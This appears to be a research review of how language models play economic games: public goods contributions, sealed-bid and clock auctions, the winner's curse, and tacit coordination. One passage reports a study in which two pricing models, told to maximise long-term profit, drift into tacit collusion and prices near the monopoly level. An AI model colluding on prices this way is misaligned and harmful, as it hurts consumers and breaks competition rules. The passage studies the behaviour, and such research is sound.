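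People typically start by contributing about half their tokens and then contribute less over time. In Teo's human data, from an experiment in St. Gallen, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. Teo ran the game with six sizes of Alibaba's 2024 Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. He tested 360 combinations of size, temperature, wording and other settings, with 24 groups of four in each. At every size, contributions rose slightly on average, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round. They fell in only a few combinations, and never as fast as in the human data.

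*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested a wider range of openly available models with the same number of players, tokens and rounds and the same return from the pot. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but none matched people's contributions at the end. So Qwen 2.5 is not the only model family whose contributions change differently from people's over repeated rounds.

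### The announced last round

Teo also compared a game known to last ten rounds with one that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The instruction-tuned version of the largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain. This is sensible, because an uncertain end can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose everyone contributes everything until somebody stops, and then nobody contributes again. A player who keeps contributing earns 32 per round for an average of five rounds, or 160 in total. A player who stops at once earns 44 in that round and then 20 per round for an average of four more, or 124 in total.

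Teo attributes the difference to recall, because the same model kept contributing its usual amount when the prompt announced the final round, at all but one of the temperatures tested. Among people, the average contribution usually drops somewhat in the last round.

In the last-round test, contributing could reflect a preference rather than a failure to think ahead, because a player who cares about the group's total earnings has no reason to stop. The prompt also asks for only a number, which leaves little room to reason backward from the end. The printed version of the prompt describes a ten-round game, lists the results of two rounds, and then announces the final round. If the models saw a history like this, the announcement may have confused them.

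Other models do stop cooperating in the last round of games with a known end. Teo reports that Affonso (2026) found this in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tested 25 models in 38 games. Teo suggests that these models are more capable than the ones in the public goods experiment. If so, the failure to respond to the last round is limited to smaller and older models.

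Stronger models may also start at the equilibrium, with no contributions to reduce. Huang and colleagues ran a 20-round public goods game with ten players, where each token returned only 0.2 tokens to the player who contributed it. GPT-3.5 contributed more as the rounds went on, like Teo's models. But Gemini 1.5 Pro got the highest possible score, which means that it contributed nothing in any round, which is the equilibrium.

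### Do flat contributions mean fixed beliefs?

The data don't establish Teo's claim that models don't revise their beliefs. Suppose each player contributes 5 tokens plus half of what she expects the others to contribute on average. If everyone starts at 10, contributions stay at 10 in every later round, even if all the players update their expectations after each round.

Teo's largest model may be a player of this kind. When told how much the others would contribute, it gave about half a token more for each extra token from them, in most cases within the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. Teo treats this as equivalent to depth of reasoning in the beauty contest. But in a single round, contributing nothing earns the most whatever the others do, so a model that gives more when others do is better described as more willing to return cooperation than a model that ignores them, not as reasoning more steps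 ahead.

For the same reason, the level-k model can't explain why people's contributions fall. A player at level 1 or higher who cares only about her own earnings would contribute nothing from the first round. People contribute less over time partly because many of them want to match the others' contributions but give slightly less, so the average keeps falling. If models don't do this, we learn something about how they cooperate but little about how many steps they reason. The study is also a working draft by one researcher and covers a single model family.

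The two sets of results can be reconciled by the feedback players receive. In the beauty contest, it usually includes the target, so a player can approach equilibrium by copying it. In Teo's game, it shows what the others contributed and what the player earned, but not what she would have earned by contributing nothing. In an example from the prompt, a player contributes 12 tokens, the others contribute 10, 14 and 8, and the player earns 25.6. She would have earned 32.8 by contributing nothing, but she has to work that out. Copying the others' average would keep her contribution at about 11. So a model that copies the numbers it is shown will approach equilibrium in the beauty contest but keep contributing about the same amount in Teo's game.

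### Separating copying from revising beliefs

Most repeated beauty contests can't distinguish a model that copies the last target from one that predicts the next average, because both lower their guesses each round. A better test would use opponents whose next move is predictable but different from their last one.

An experimenter could program a large group of opponents so that their average alternates between 20 and 40, with p = 2/3. After a round at 20, a player who copies the last target guesses 13.3, while a player who has noticed the pattern expects 40 and guesses 26.7. After a round at 40, the two guesses are reversed. The experimenter could also ask for a prediction of the average before each guess. If a model predicts 40 but guesses 13.3, it has failed to use its updated prediction in its guess.

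Running the contest without feedback would also help, because the models would have nothing to copy. Weber did this with people and found that their numbers still fell over repeated rounds. If models' numbers also fell, copying couldn't be the explanation.

No study from 2026 appears to have run the test with alternating opponents. The closest may be the repeated beauty contest by Natarajkumar and colleagues, in which larger models tracked their opponents better. This suggests that some models do more than copy, but it doesn't show that they revise their beliefs, because if opponents' numbers fall steadily, a model can predict them fairly well just by continuing the trend.

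## How do language models bid in auctions?

In a sealed-bid auction, each player privately submits one bid and the highest bidder wins the item. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, a player's best bid is the same whatever the others do, but if the winner pays their own bid, each player has to predict how the others will bid. In decades of experiments, economists have found that people make systematic mistakes in both kinds of auction.

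### Why the standard auctions can't measure depth

Suppose three bidders each know what an item is worth to them, and these values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. One bidder values the item at 30.

In a second-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 30 should bid 30. Bidding 35 changes the outcome only if the highest other bid is between 30 and 35, and then she pays more than the item is worth to her. Bidding 25 changes the outcome only if the highest other bid is between 25 and 30, and then she misses a profit. Bidding her value is therefore a dominant strategy.

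In a first-price auction, a bidder who values the item at 30 gains nothing if she wins with a bid of 30, so she has to bid less and accept a lower chance of winning. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of a bidder's value. With three bidders that is two thirds, so she should bid 20.

A level-1 player expects the other two to bid at random between 0 and the maximum. Her chance of beating both is proportional to b², where b is her bid, so with a value of v her expected profit is proportional to

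(v − b) × b²

With a value of 30, this comes to 3,888 for a bid of 18, 4,000 for a bid of 20 and 3,872 for a bid of 22. The peak is always at b = 2v/3, which is the equilibrium bid. A level-2 player expects the others to bid two thirds of their values. Their bids are then random over a shorter range, but her best bid is still two thirds of her value. The same holds at higher levels, so every player from level 1 upward bids 20 when her value is 30.

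We therefore can't infer how many steps ahead a bidder thought from a bid of 20, or from a bid of 30 in the second-price auction. To measure depth, we need an auction in which bidders at each level of reasoning bid differently, like the all-pay auction in Zhang and Sarkar's experiment. The standard auctions are useful for testing whether a bidder responds to the payment rule at all.

### Five models and seven formats

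Shah, Zhu and colleagues compared language models with people in seven auction formats in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, revised September 2026). They tested three standard models, GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), along with the reasoning model GPT-5 mini (August 2025) and Meta's small Llama 3 8B. In each auction, three copies of one model bid against one another. The researchers explained the rules to each copy in the prompt and instructed it to maximize its expected profit. Each copy wrote a short plan before bidding.

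The formats differ in payment rule, in what bidders know and in how they bid. Bidders' values may be independent or "affiliated", meaning that they share a common part and tend to be high or low together. In common-value auctions, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a rough estimate of its value. The clock auctions are second-price auctions in which the price rises step by step and bidders choose at each step whether to stay or leave. Bidders can see how many others have left in an open clock auction but not in a closed one.

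The table shows how far bids were from the theoretical benchmark on average, as a percentage of the average benchmark bid. Dashes mark cells with fewer than ten usable bids.

| Format | People | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 59.5 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 30.2 |
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.1 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 38.2 | 0.1 |
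| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 30.9 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 32.3 | 14.8 |
| Second-price, affiliated values | 9.3 | 8.0 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 53.1 | 1.4 |
| Closed clock, affiliated values | 5.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | – | – | – |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.6 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 54.9 | 0.2 |
| Open clock, affiliated values | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – |

GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly at the benchmark in all three sealed-bid formats with private values. In the clock auctions, it output the dominant strategy and never went through the price steps, so there were no bids to score.

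The standard models often err in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions with independent values, about 92% of people's wrong bids are above their value. Among the models' bids that missed the benchmark by more than 2%, 81% of GPT-4o's, 94% of Llama's and all of Gemini's were too low. Only Claude mostly overbid, as people do, and it too underbid when values were affiliated. Limited depth of reasoning can't explain errors in either direction here, because every player above level 0 bids its value.

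Shah and colleagues put more weight on how the formats rank by difficulty. For the three standard models, as for people, first-price auctions produce larger errors than second-price ones, and clock auctions produce smaller errors than sealed-bid ones wherever there are enough data. In 8 of the 10 pairs of private-value formats, the same format is harder for GPT-4o and for people. Llama's ranking of the three sealed-bid formats is the reverse of people's, and GPT-5 mini's errors are too small to rank. Shah and colleagues conclude that a designer could use standard models to screen which of two auction formats people will find harder, but not to predict the size or direction of people's mistakes.

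The human figures need some caution because Shah and colleagues didn't have people's individual bids and reconstructed them from published summaries. For first-price auctions, the summaries come from an experiment with groups of five and ten bidders, whereas the models bid in groups of three. A bid equal to value is 25% above the equilibrium with five bidders but 50% above it with three. So although Claude's 24.1% is almost identical to people's 24.8%, the two didn't necessarily bid alike. The reconstruction also seems inconsistent. Shah and colleagues put 75% of people's first-price bids at equilibrium in one table, but explain the 24.8% by saying that people bid close to their full value.

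### One habit for every payment rule

The ranking of first-price above second-price auctions may reflect how little models adjust their bids to the payment rule, rather than a difference in difficulty. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) compared GPT-4o's bids in first-price, second-price and third-price auctions, the last of which charge the winner the third-highest bid. GPT-4o said it would bid below its value in 66%, 68% and 60% of its plans, respectively, and its bids averaged 82%, 88% and 88% of its value. With three bidders, the benchmark is 67% of value in first-price auctions, 100% in second-price auctions and above 100% in third-price auctions, so GPT-4o hardly reacted to the payment rule. In a smaller set of auctions, average bids as a share of value also changed by only 5 to 10 percentage points across the three rules for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and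 Google's Gemma 3 27B.

A bidder who always bids 85% of her value would bid 27.5% above the benchmark in a three-bidder first-price auction and 15% below it in a second-price auction. Her error would be larger in the first-price auction, matching the human ranking, even if she never noticed which auction she was in. Any other fixed share above 80% would produce the same ranking.

The ranking reverses if a bidder always bids the same share of her value and that share is below 80%. At 43%, she would be off by 36% in the first-price auction and 57% in the second-price one, close to Llama's 38% and 55%. Llama may therefore have had the same kind of habit as the larger models, but with a lower share. Its reversed ranking doesn't have to mean that it found different auctions difficult.

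A fixed habit would also explain why Shah and colleagues found no learning when GPT-4o played 15 rounds. In first-price auctions, its average error was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five. In second-price auctions, its average error was 12.8% in the first five and 14.5% in the last five. Models that repeat the beauty contest usually see the target, which gives them a good number to copy. GPT-4o saw everyone's bids, the price and its own profit after each auction, but it had a new value in the next round and would have had to work out what a different bid would have earned.

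The models do respond to some rules. Shah and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-4o bid in a simplified eBay auction with ten periods, where bidders could raise their maximum bids over time. With a fixed end, the winner last raised its bid in the final period in 63% of auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late change of leader, only 7% of winners made their last increase in the last scheduled period. Human bidders also bid late far more often on eBay, which has a fixed end, than on Amazon's early auction site, which extended auctions. Waiting makes sense only if a bidder expects others to react to an early bid, so the GPT-4o result is better evidence of thinking about opponents than anything in the sealed-bid results, though it comes from only 30 auctions under each rule.

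### The winner's curse

In a common-value auction, the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win. Suppose the value could be anything in a wide range and each bidder's estimate may be off by up to 20 in either direction. A bidder whose estimate is 100 expects the item to be worth 100. If she learns that hers is the highest of three estimates, she should lower this to 90, and if it is the highest of seven, to 85. The general rule is

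expected value if highest = estimate − 20 × (n − 1)/(n + 1)

A bidder who overlooks this correction risks paying too much whenever she wins, a mistake known as the winner's curse.

In 2007, Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri showed that level-k reasoning can explain the mistake. A level-1 player thinks the others bid at random, without regard to their estimates. If they did, she would learn nothing about the item by outbidding them, and she would be right to keep valuing it at 100. As in the beauty contest, she reasons correctly from a wrong belief about the other players. A level-2 player expects the others' bids to rise with their estimates, so she lowers her valuation to allow for the fact that winning would suggest the others had lower estimates.

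Shah and colleagues report that all five models, like people, show a stronger winner's curse in first-price than in second-price auctions. This is a weak test of whether the models bid like people. If bidders make the same bids under both rules, the first-price winner pays at least as much as the second-price winner, because she pays the highest bid instead of the second-highest. Any bidder who overpays and doesn't adjust much to the payment rule will therefore show the human pattern.

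They also measured how much GPT-4o's winners earned in larger groups. The item was worth between 20 and 29, and each estimate was off by up to 20. The last two columns show what winners would earn on average if every bidder bid 78% of its estimate.

| Bidders | GPT-4o, first-price | GPT-4o, second-price | Fixed 78%, first-price | Fixed 78%, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.5 | 1.3 | −4.0 | 2.3 |
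| 5 | −4.4 | 0.1 | −5.0 | 0.2 |
| 6 | −5.5 | −2.8 | −5.8 | −1.3 |
| 7 | −5.6 | −2.8 | −6.3 | −2.4 |

Losses grow with the number of bidders, as they do for people. In a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, people lost $1.68 on average in groups of four and $3.68 in groups of seven. But bidding the fixed share, which involves no beliefs about opponents, gives nearly the same results as GPT-4o.

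Level-1 reasoning fits GPT-4o's losses badly. With these ranges, an estimate anywhere from 9 to 40 is equally likely whatever the item is worth, so it gives no information about the value. A level-1 player who knew the ranges would expect a value of 24.5 after any such estimate and would never bid above 29. GPT-4o's winners paid about 30 on average in first-price auctions with six or seven bidders, which is more than the item could be worth. Either the prompt didn't make the range clear or GPT-4o ignored it and treated its estimate as the value, and both are more basic problems than misjudging what winning implies about the item's value.

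This design also makes the five models' deviations in common-value auctions hard to interpret. Shah and colleagues' first-price formula applies only to estimates far from the ends of the value range. Here the range is only 9 wide and errors can reach 20, so no estimate qualifies. GPT-5 mini's 30.2% deviation may therefore overstate or understate its mistakes. The average losses don't depend on the formula, and they show that GPT-4o would have done better by not bidding.

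### Which rules and prompts bring bids closer to value

In a second-price auction, a prompt can help a bidder even if it contains no information about the bidder's opponents. Zhu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, in groups of three bidders whose values ranged from $0 to $49.

Replacing the sealed bid with a closed clock was the most effective change tested. The table shows how far the average bid was from the bidder's value.

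| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The economist Shengwu Li explained in 2017 why a clock auction should be easier for people. While the price is below her value, a bidder earns nothing if she leaves, and she can't do worse than that if she plans to stay until the price reaches her value. She can therefore see that staying is right without considering what anyone else might do. With a sealed bid, she has to compare each possible bid against each possible set of opposing bids to see that bidding her value is best. Li calls auctions like the clock "obviously strategy-proof".

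The clock may also help models because they don't have to name a bid, so they can't set it too low. In sealed auctions, their most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which is sensible in a first-price auction but a mistake in a second-price one. In the clock auction, even models that didn't write down the rule of staying while the price is below value left at about the right price.

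The other experiments kept the sealed bid and added text to the prompt. The table shows how far bids were from value on average, whether above or below, for eight of the twenty additions.

| Text added to the prompt | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| The possible outcomes of a bid, laid out as two paths | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| A statement that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 | $1.95 |
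| A statement that every bidder is rational and knows the others are | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| An instruction to consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| The payment described as a "price to win" set by the other bids | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Questions about what the opponents think you will do | $3.16 | $3.87 |
| Questions about what the opponents will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| A risk-averse role | $3.20 | $4.71 |

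The two texts that helped most both state that the model's bid doesn't set the price it pays. Asking the model to reason about the worst case, without giving it that fact, made little difference overall. The evidence for the two best texts is only suggestive. Their effects were significant in the main statistical test, but narrowly missed the usual threshold once Zhu and colleagues corrected for having tried twenty texts. A stricter test that treats each model as one observation didn't confirm the effects.

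Prompting models to think about their opponents made their bids worse in second-price auctions, where predicting other bids has no use. Such predictions did help GPT-4 in the K-Level Reasoning study's water auctions. In a second-price auction, one GPT-4o bidder with a value of $33 predicted that the others would bid $25 to $30 and bid $31 to beat them. That plan makes sense only if the winner pays their own bid. More reasoning about other players can therefore move a model away from equilibrium if it gets the rules wrong.

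The models' bids improved, but their explanations didn't. The models had been told that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, but none of the 600 plans they then wrote mentioned this. Explanations and bids were still closely related, since a model whose plan named a dollar amount nearly always bid that amount. But the plans were short, typically 68 words, so a model may have used the information without mentioning it.

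Shah and colleagues kept the sealed bid but told models to think of it as the price at which they would leave a rising clock auction. GPT-4o's average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. Claude's improvement is doubtful because the share of its bids within 2% of its value dropped from 28% to 7%. Having models answer at each price seems to help more reliably than asking them to imagine the clock.

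Newer models have little to gain from these prompts. Zhu and colleagues also tested GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose bids in the ordinary second-price auction were only $0.03 from their values on average. But unfamiliar wording can still lead a model to apply the wrong textbook solution. When the prompt described the payment as a "price to win", Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans, most of them under this description, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a first-price auction, although it wasn't bidding in one. In that equilibrium, bidders bid a third less than their value. A third of the average value is about $8.20, so this mistake accounts for nearly all of the error. The description did not affect GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini.

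### When the model knows its chance of winning

A model that bids too high may have wrong beliefs about its opponents, or it may have trouble turning correct beliefs into a bid. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, removed the first possibility by giving models the chance of winning at each bid. A model sees its value and a list of five or seven bids, and has to choose the one with the highest expected profit:

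chance of winning × (value − bid)

If a bidder values an item at $200, for example, a bid of $100 with a 40% chance of winning earns $40 on average, and a bid of $150 with a 70% chance earns $35. The $100 bid is better, even though it wins less often.

Khaleti and colleagues tested six small reasoning models from the first half of 2025, with 4 to 14 billion parameters each. They based the chances of winning on 628 eBay auctions and forced each model to stop reasoning after a set number of tokens, from 0 to 768. In another condition, the models could stop on their own, up to a limit of 4,096 tokens. The table shows the profit from the chosen bids as a percentage of the highest profit available.

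| Model | 0 tokens | 256 | 512 | 768 | Up to 4,096, own stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 8B | 78 | 76 | 84 | 95 | 98 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 72 | 76 | 76 | 83 | 96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75 | 77 | 87 | 92 | 98 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76 | 78 | 82 | 91 | 98 |
| Qwen3 14B | 75 | 77 | 83 | 92 | 98 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 74 | 75 | 88 | 90 | not tested |

Choosing at random would score 71%. A calculator that uses the displayed probabilities scores 98% rather than 100%, because the scoring uses a separate set of auctions. Without reasoning, the models did little better than random choice, but with enough reasoning most of them matched the calculator.

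The extra room to reason had a large effect, but not on how far the models reasoned about other players, since the task doesn't require predicting anyone. The first 256 tokens hardly helped because the models needed roughly 450 to 850 to work through the whole list. A model that runs out of tokens may therefore look like a poor strategist when it hasn't finished calculating. The standard models in the auction experiments had to keep their plans to 50 or 100 words, far less than these small models needed for an easier task, though larger models may need less.

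Results also depend on how the experimenter asks for the answer. When Khaleti and colleagues asked Phi-4-mini-reasoning for its choice at 768 tokens without first closing its reasoning, it made up only 42% of its gap to the calculator. When they closed the reasoning first, it made up 84%. The reasoning usually contained the right choice already, but the first method had failed to retrieve it.

Some mistakes remained whatever the method. Models sometimes calculated every option's profit, ranked the best one first and then chose another. When they answered wrongly, they also tended to choose the highest bid on the list. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models, the highest bid made up 40% to 48% of wrong answers at 768 tokens, compared with about 18% expected by chance. The options were in random order, so their position can't be the reason. This tendency was much weaker in the other two models. A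 second set of tests, based on a simulated advertising market, gave similar results overall.

A model can therefore bid too high in a first-price auction without overestimating the competition. These models had exact information about their competition, and some still seemed to favor the bid most likely to win. A researcher who assumed they were best-responding and inferred their beliefs from their bids would wrongly conclude that they expected tougher opponents.

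### Low bids that need not be shallow

When an auction is repeated, bids that look too low may be profitable. Suppose two bidders each value an item at $1 in a single first-price auction, with bids in whole cents. A level-1 player facing random bids would offer about 50 cents. A level-2 player would offer 51 to beat that, and players at higher levels would bid more until almost no profit was left. On this scale, a bid of 10 cents would seem to show no reasoning about the other bidder.

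If the same two bidders meet repeatedly, 10 cents can be a good bid. When both bid 10 cents and ties are broken at random, each earns an average of 45 cents per auction. A bidder who switches to 11 cents earns 89 cents once, but almost nothing after that if her rival responds by bidding near $1 from then on. Staying at 10 cents is already better over two auctions, 90 cents to 89, and the advantage grows with each additional auction. Seeing this takes more foresight than outbidding does, because a player has to think about how the rival will react.

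Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that language models reach this kind of outcome without being told to cooperate. In their main experiment, two models repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each was told to maximize its own firm's long-term profit, and could see the other's past prices but not communicate with it. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level. The result also held for GPT-5.2 with reasoning effort set to high. Fish and colleagues report similar results in first-price auctions, where a low bid is the equivalent of a high price.

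A small change in the prompt's wording had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but under the first, profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A researcher who inferred levels of reasoning from these prices would conclude that the sentence about sales had changed how far the model reasoned about other players, when it had more likely changed the model's goal.

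It is less certain whether the models anticipate retaliation. Fish and colleagues found that a model's price tended to follow its competitor's previous price. They interpreted this as reward and punishment, but a model that merely imitated its competitor would produce the same pattern. They have better evidence from an experiment in which they replaced a model's written plans partway through the game. Plans to avoid a price war raised the model's next price by about 5% of the monopoly markup, and plans to undercut the competitor lowered it by about as much. So when a model's plans included concerns about a price war, those concerns affected its price.

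## Can language models coordinate without communicating?

Coordination games have several equilibria, so even a player who knows them all has to guess which one the others expect. Two firms face a more complex version of this problem when they try to avoid a price war by setting similar prices without talking to each other. Copies of a language model match each other's choices in coordination games far more often than people do, mostly because they share the same biases. Those biases make coordination harder when the copies need to choose differently.

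### Four games with more than one equilibrium

The payoffs below for Battle of the Sexes and the stag hunt come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The payoffs for the minimum-effort game come from *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026).

- In pure coordination, two players each pick an option. Both earn 1 if they pick the same one and nothing otherwise.
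- In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to match but prefer different options. If both pick A, player 1 earns 10 and player 2 earns 7. If both pick B, player 1 earns 7 and player 2 earns 10. If they differ, neither earns anything.
- In the stag hunt, two hunters who both go for the stag earn 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare earns 3 if the other goes for the stag and 2 if both go for hares. A hunter who goes for the stag alone earns nothing.
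- In the minimum-effort game, ten players each choose an effort from 0 to 10. Each earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus her own effort.

In all four games, everyone making the same choice is an equilibrium, whichever choice it is. Pure coordination with ten options therefore has ten equally good equilibria of this kind. There are also equilibria in which players randomize, and these can be bad for everyone. In the randomized equilibrium of Battle of the Sexes, each player picks her favourite option 59% of the time. The two match less than half the time and earn 4.1 each on average, less than the 7 a player earns when both choose the other's favourite.

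In the stag hunt and the minimum-effort game, one equilibrium is best for everybody, but aiming for it is risky. Hunting the stag has a higher expected payoff only if the other hunter is more than two-thirds likely to hunt it too. In the minimum-effort game, suppose a player thinks that each of the nine others will choose either 10 or 0. Choosing 10 is then better than choosing 0 only if the chance that all nine choose 10 is above one half. If they choose independently, each must be about 93% likely to choose 10.

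### What comes to mind

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that people often solve these problems by choosing an option that stands out, known as a focal point. People who have to pick the same side of a coin, for example, usually choose heads. The standard theory can't explain this because it ignores the options' names, which are all that distinguish heads from tails.

The level-k model can take the names of the options into account. A level-0 player picks whatever comes to mind, and a level-1 player picks what she thinks will come to the other player's mind. If the question is to name a month, a level-0 player might name the month of her birthday, while a level-1 player names one that she thinks most people would choose. A level-2 player expects her partner to name that month, so she names it too, as do players at higher levels. We therefore can't tell from a match how many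 steps of reasoning the players took. They may not have taken any if the same month comes to everyone's mind.

In games about amounts or risks, the level-k model usually assumes that level-0 players choose at random, and it then predicts poor results. Against a hunter who picks at random, going for the stag earns 2 on average and going for a hare earns 2.5, so players at level 1 and above all go for hares. In the minimum-effort game, the chance that none of nine random players chooses 0 is only 42%, so even an effort of 1 loses money on average, and players at level 1 and above all choose 0. More steps of this reasoning therefore can't explain how a group reaches the best outcome in either game.

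Some experiments reward players for choosing different answers from each other. A level-1 player then avoids whatever she thinks will come to her partner's mind. But if both players do this and have the same idea of an unlikely answer, they choose the same one. More steps of reasoning don't help two players who think alike, because they make the same choice at every step, so they can only choose differently by chance or because of some difference between them.

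### Matching without any reasoning about the partner

Suppose a model has to name one of ten labels. The chance that two copies name the same one is the sum of the squared probabilities:

chance of a match = p₁² + p₂² + … + p₁₀²

If two copies of a model choose independently from ten labels, and each picks the same favourite with probability 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly, they match on the favourite with probability 0.49 and on one of the other nine with probability 0.01. They therefore match half the time, compared with 10% for random choice, without reasoning about each other.

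The same habit hurts when the copies have to choose differently. They succeed 50% of the time, while random choice would succeed 90% of the time. It also hurts when two models with different favourites try to match. If each picks its own favourite 70% of the time, they match only 5.6% of the time, which is worse than chance.

A high matching rate is weak evidence that players reason about each other unless we know how often they match when nobody asks them to. If copies of a model match 50% of the time out of habit, only a rise above 50% is a sign that they are reasoning about their partner. Copies that took their partner's habit into account would always choose the favourite label and match every time.

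### Naming a city, a colour or a number

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this baseline by asking 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Players were told either to give any valid answer, to give the same answer as a partner, or to give a different answer from their partner. The people could win a $1 bonus, while the models only received the instruction. In November 2025, each model answered each question 50 times under each instruction, with a new query each time. The table shows how often two answers matched.

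| Players | Any valid answer | Told to match | Told to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Copies of one model, average of 16 | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Pairs of different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61% | 85% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65% | 75% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 74% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89% | 79% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% | 92% | 93% |

When told to match, copies of a model gave the same answer 41 percentage points more often than people did. But the gap was 44 points when they only had to give a valid answer, so shared habits can account for the whole lead. The instruction to match raised agreement by 17 points for people and 14 for the models, although the models had less room to improve. In the most extreme case, copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed just as often when told to differ as when told to match, so the model would look like an excellent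 coordinator in an experiment that only asked for matches.

Most of the other models did respond to the goal. The prompts for matching and differing are identical except for the goal, so the goal must explain the gap between 72% and 27%. The rise from 58% to 72% is harder to attribute to the goal, because the matching and differing prompts also tell the model to think thoroughly and the baseline prompt doesn't.

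The best evidence that models do more than follow habits is that their answers changed when they were told to match another player's. They said 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number, but 79% of the time when told to match. The letter e went from their fifth most common answer to half of all their answers. The models switched from their usual answers to more obvious ones, as a level-1 player would, and many wrote about what the other player would find obvious. However, they may associate the instruction to match with standard answers, without predicting anyone in particular.

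Ballestero and colleagues tested whether the partner's identity matters by telling the models that they faced an identical copy or a person, instead of another language model. Average agreement changed by 2 points or less, and no change was statistically significant. This is a weak test, though, because it measures agreement between copies that received the same prompt. Agreement would stay the same if every copy switched its answer from e to a when it expected a human partner. Comparing the models' answers with those of the 301 people would show whether models adapt to a human partner.

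The models were much worse than people at choosing differently, even though they could list plenty of valid answers. When Ballestero and colleagues told them to list up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time, compared with 27% when they were just told to differ. In their written reasoning, models that had to differ mostly looked for obscure answers. That would work well against a partner who gives an obvious answer like Paris, but a copy looks for obscure answers in the same way. Reasoning models agreed less often than standard ones when told to differ, and were about as good at matching.

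Raising the temperature makes the models' answers more random, which should help them differ and hurt their matching. The results went in that direction but were not statistically significant. The lowest temperature significantly raised agreement under all three instructions. At every temperature tested, people were better than the models at differing and worse at matching.

### Picking, guessing and coordinating

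Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) came even closer to separating the levels in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave models 28 multiple-choice questions from a 2010 experiment in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The three instructions in that experiment were to pick any option, to guess what a partner had picked, and to coordinate with a partner. Picking corresponds to level 0 and guessing to level 1.

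In their main comparison, Aharon and colleagues tested seven openly available models: three Llama models, two Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B and 120B. Each model answered every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The researchers multiplied the chance of a match by the number of options, so random choice scores about 1 however many there are.

The models matched each other more often than people did when they only had to pick an answer. Their lead shrank when they had to guess a partner's answer or coordinate with a partner. They did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. So people gained more than the models did from thinking about a partner, and the models' lead in picking came from shared habits. Models from the same family also matched each other better than a mixed group did, as we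 would expect if similar training produces similar favourites.

Aharon and colleagues think the models did worse in Nottingham because people there relied on what the options mean in their culture, while the models tended to choose options that are central in some way. They tried three prompts to fix this. Asking for the option that stands out most to humans had little effect, as did asking the model to consider several ways an option can stand out. When asked for the option most culturally relevant to humans, the models did as well as people or better. The models evidently had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it unprompted. However, this prompt also gives every model the same rule, which would help them match even if none of them thought about its partner.

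Aharon and colleagues ran gpt-oss at low, medium and high reasoning effort and found that more reasoning did not reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often wrote a long analysis and then settled on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list. This rule would work if both players saw the options in the same order, but the order varied between runs. The result fits the level-k account, in which players need only one step of reasoning to match and any further steps lead to the same answer.

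### When the players want different matches

In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to match but prefer different options, so habits alone can't settle which one they choose. If both insist on their favourite, they never match. When the game repeats, people often alternate between the two options. If each match gives 10 points to the player who prefers that option and 7 to the other, alternating earns each player 85 points over ten rounds.

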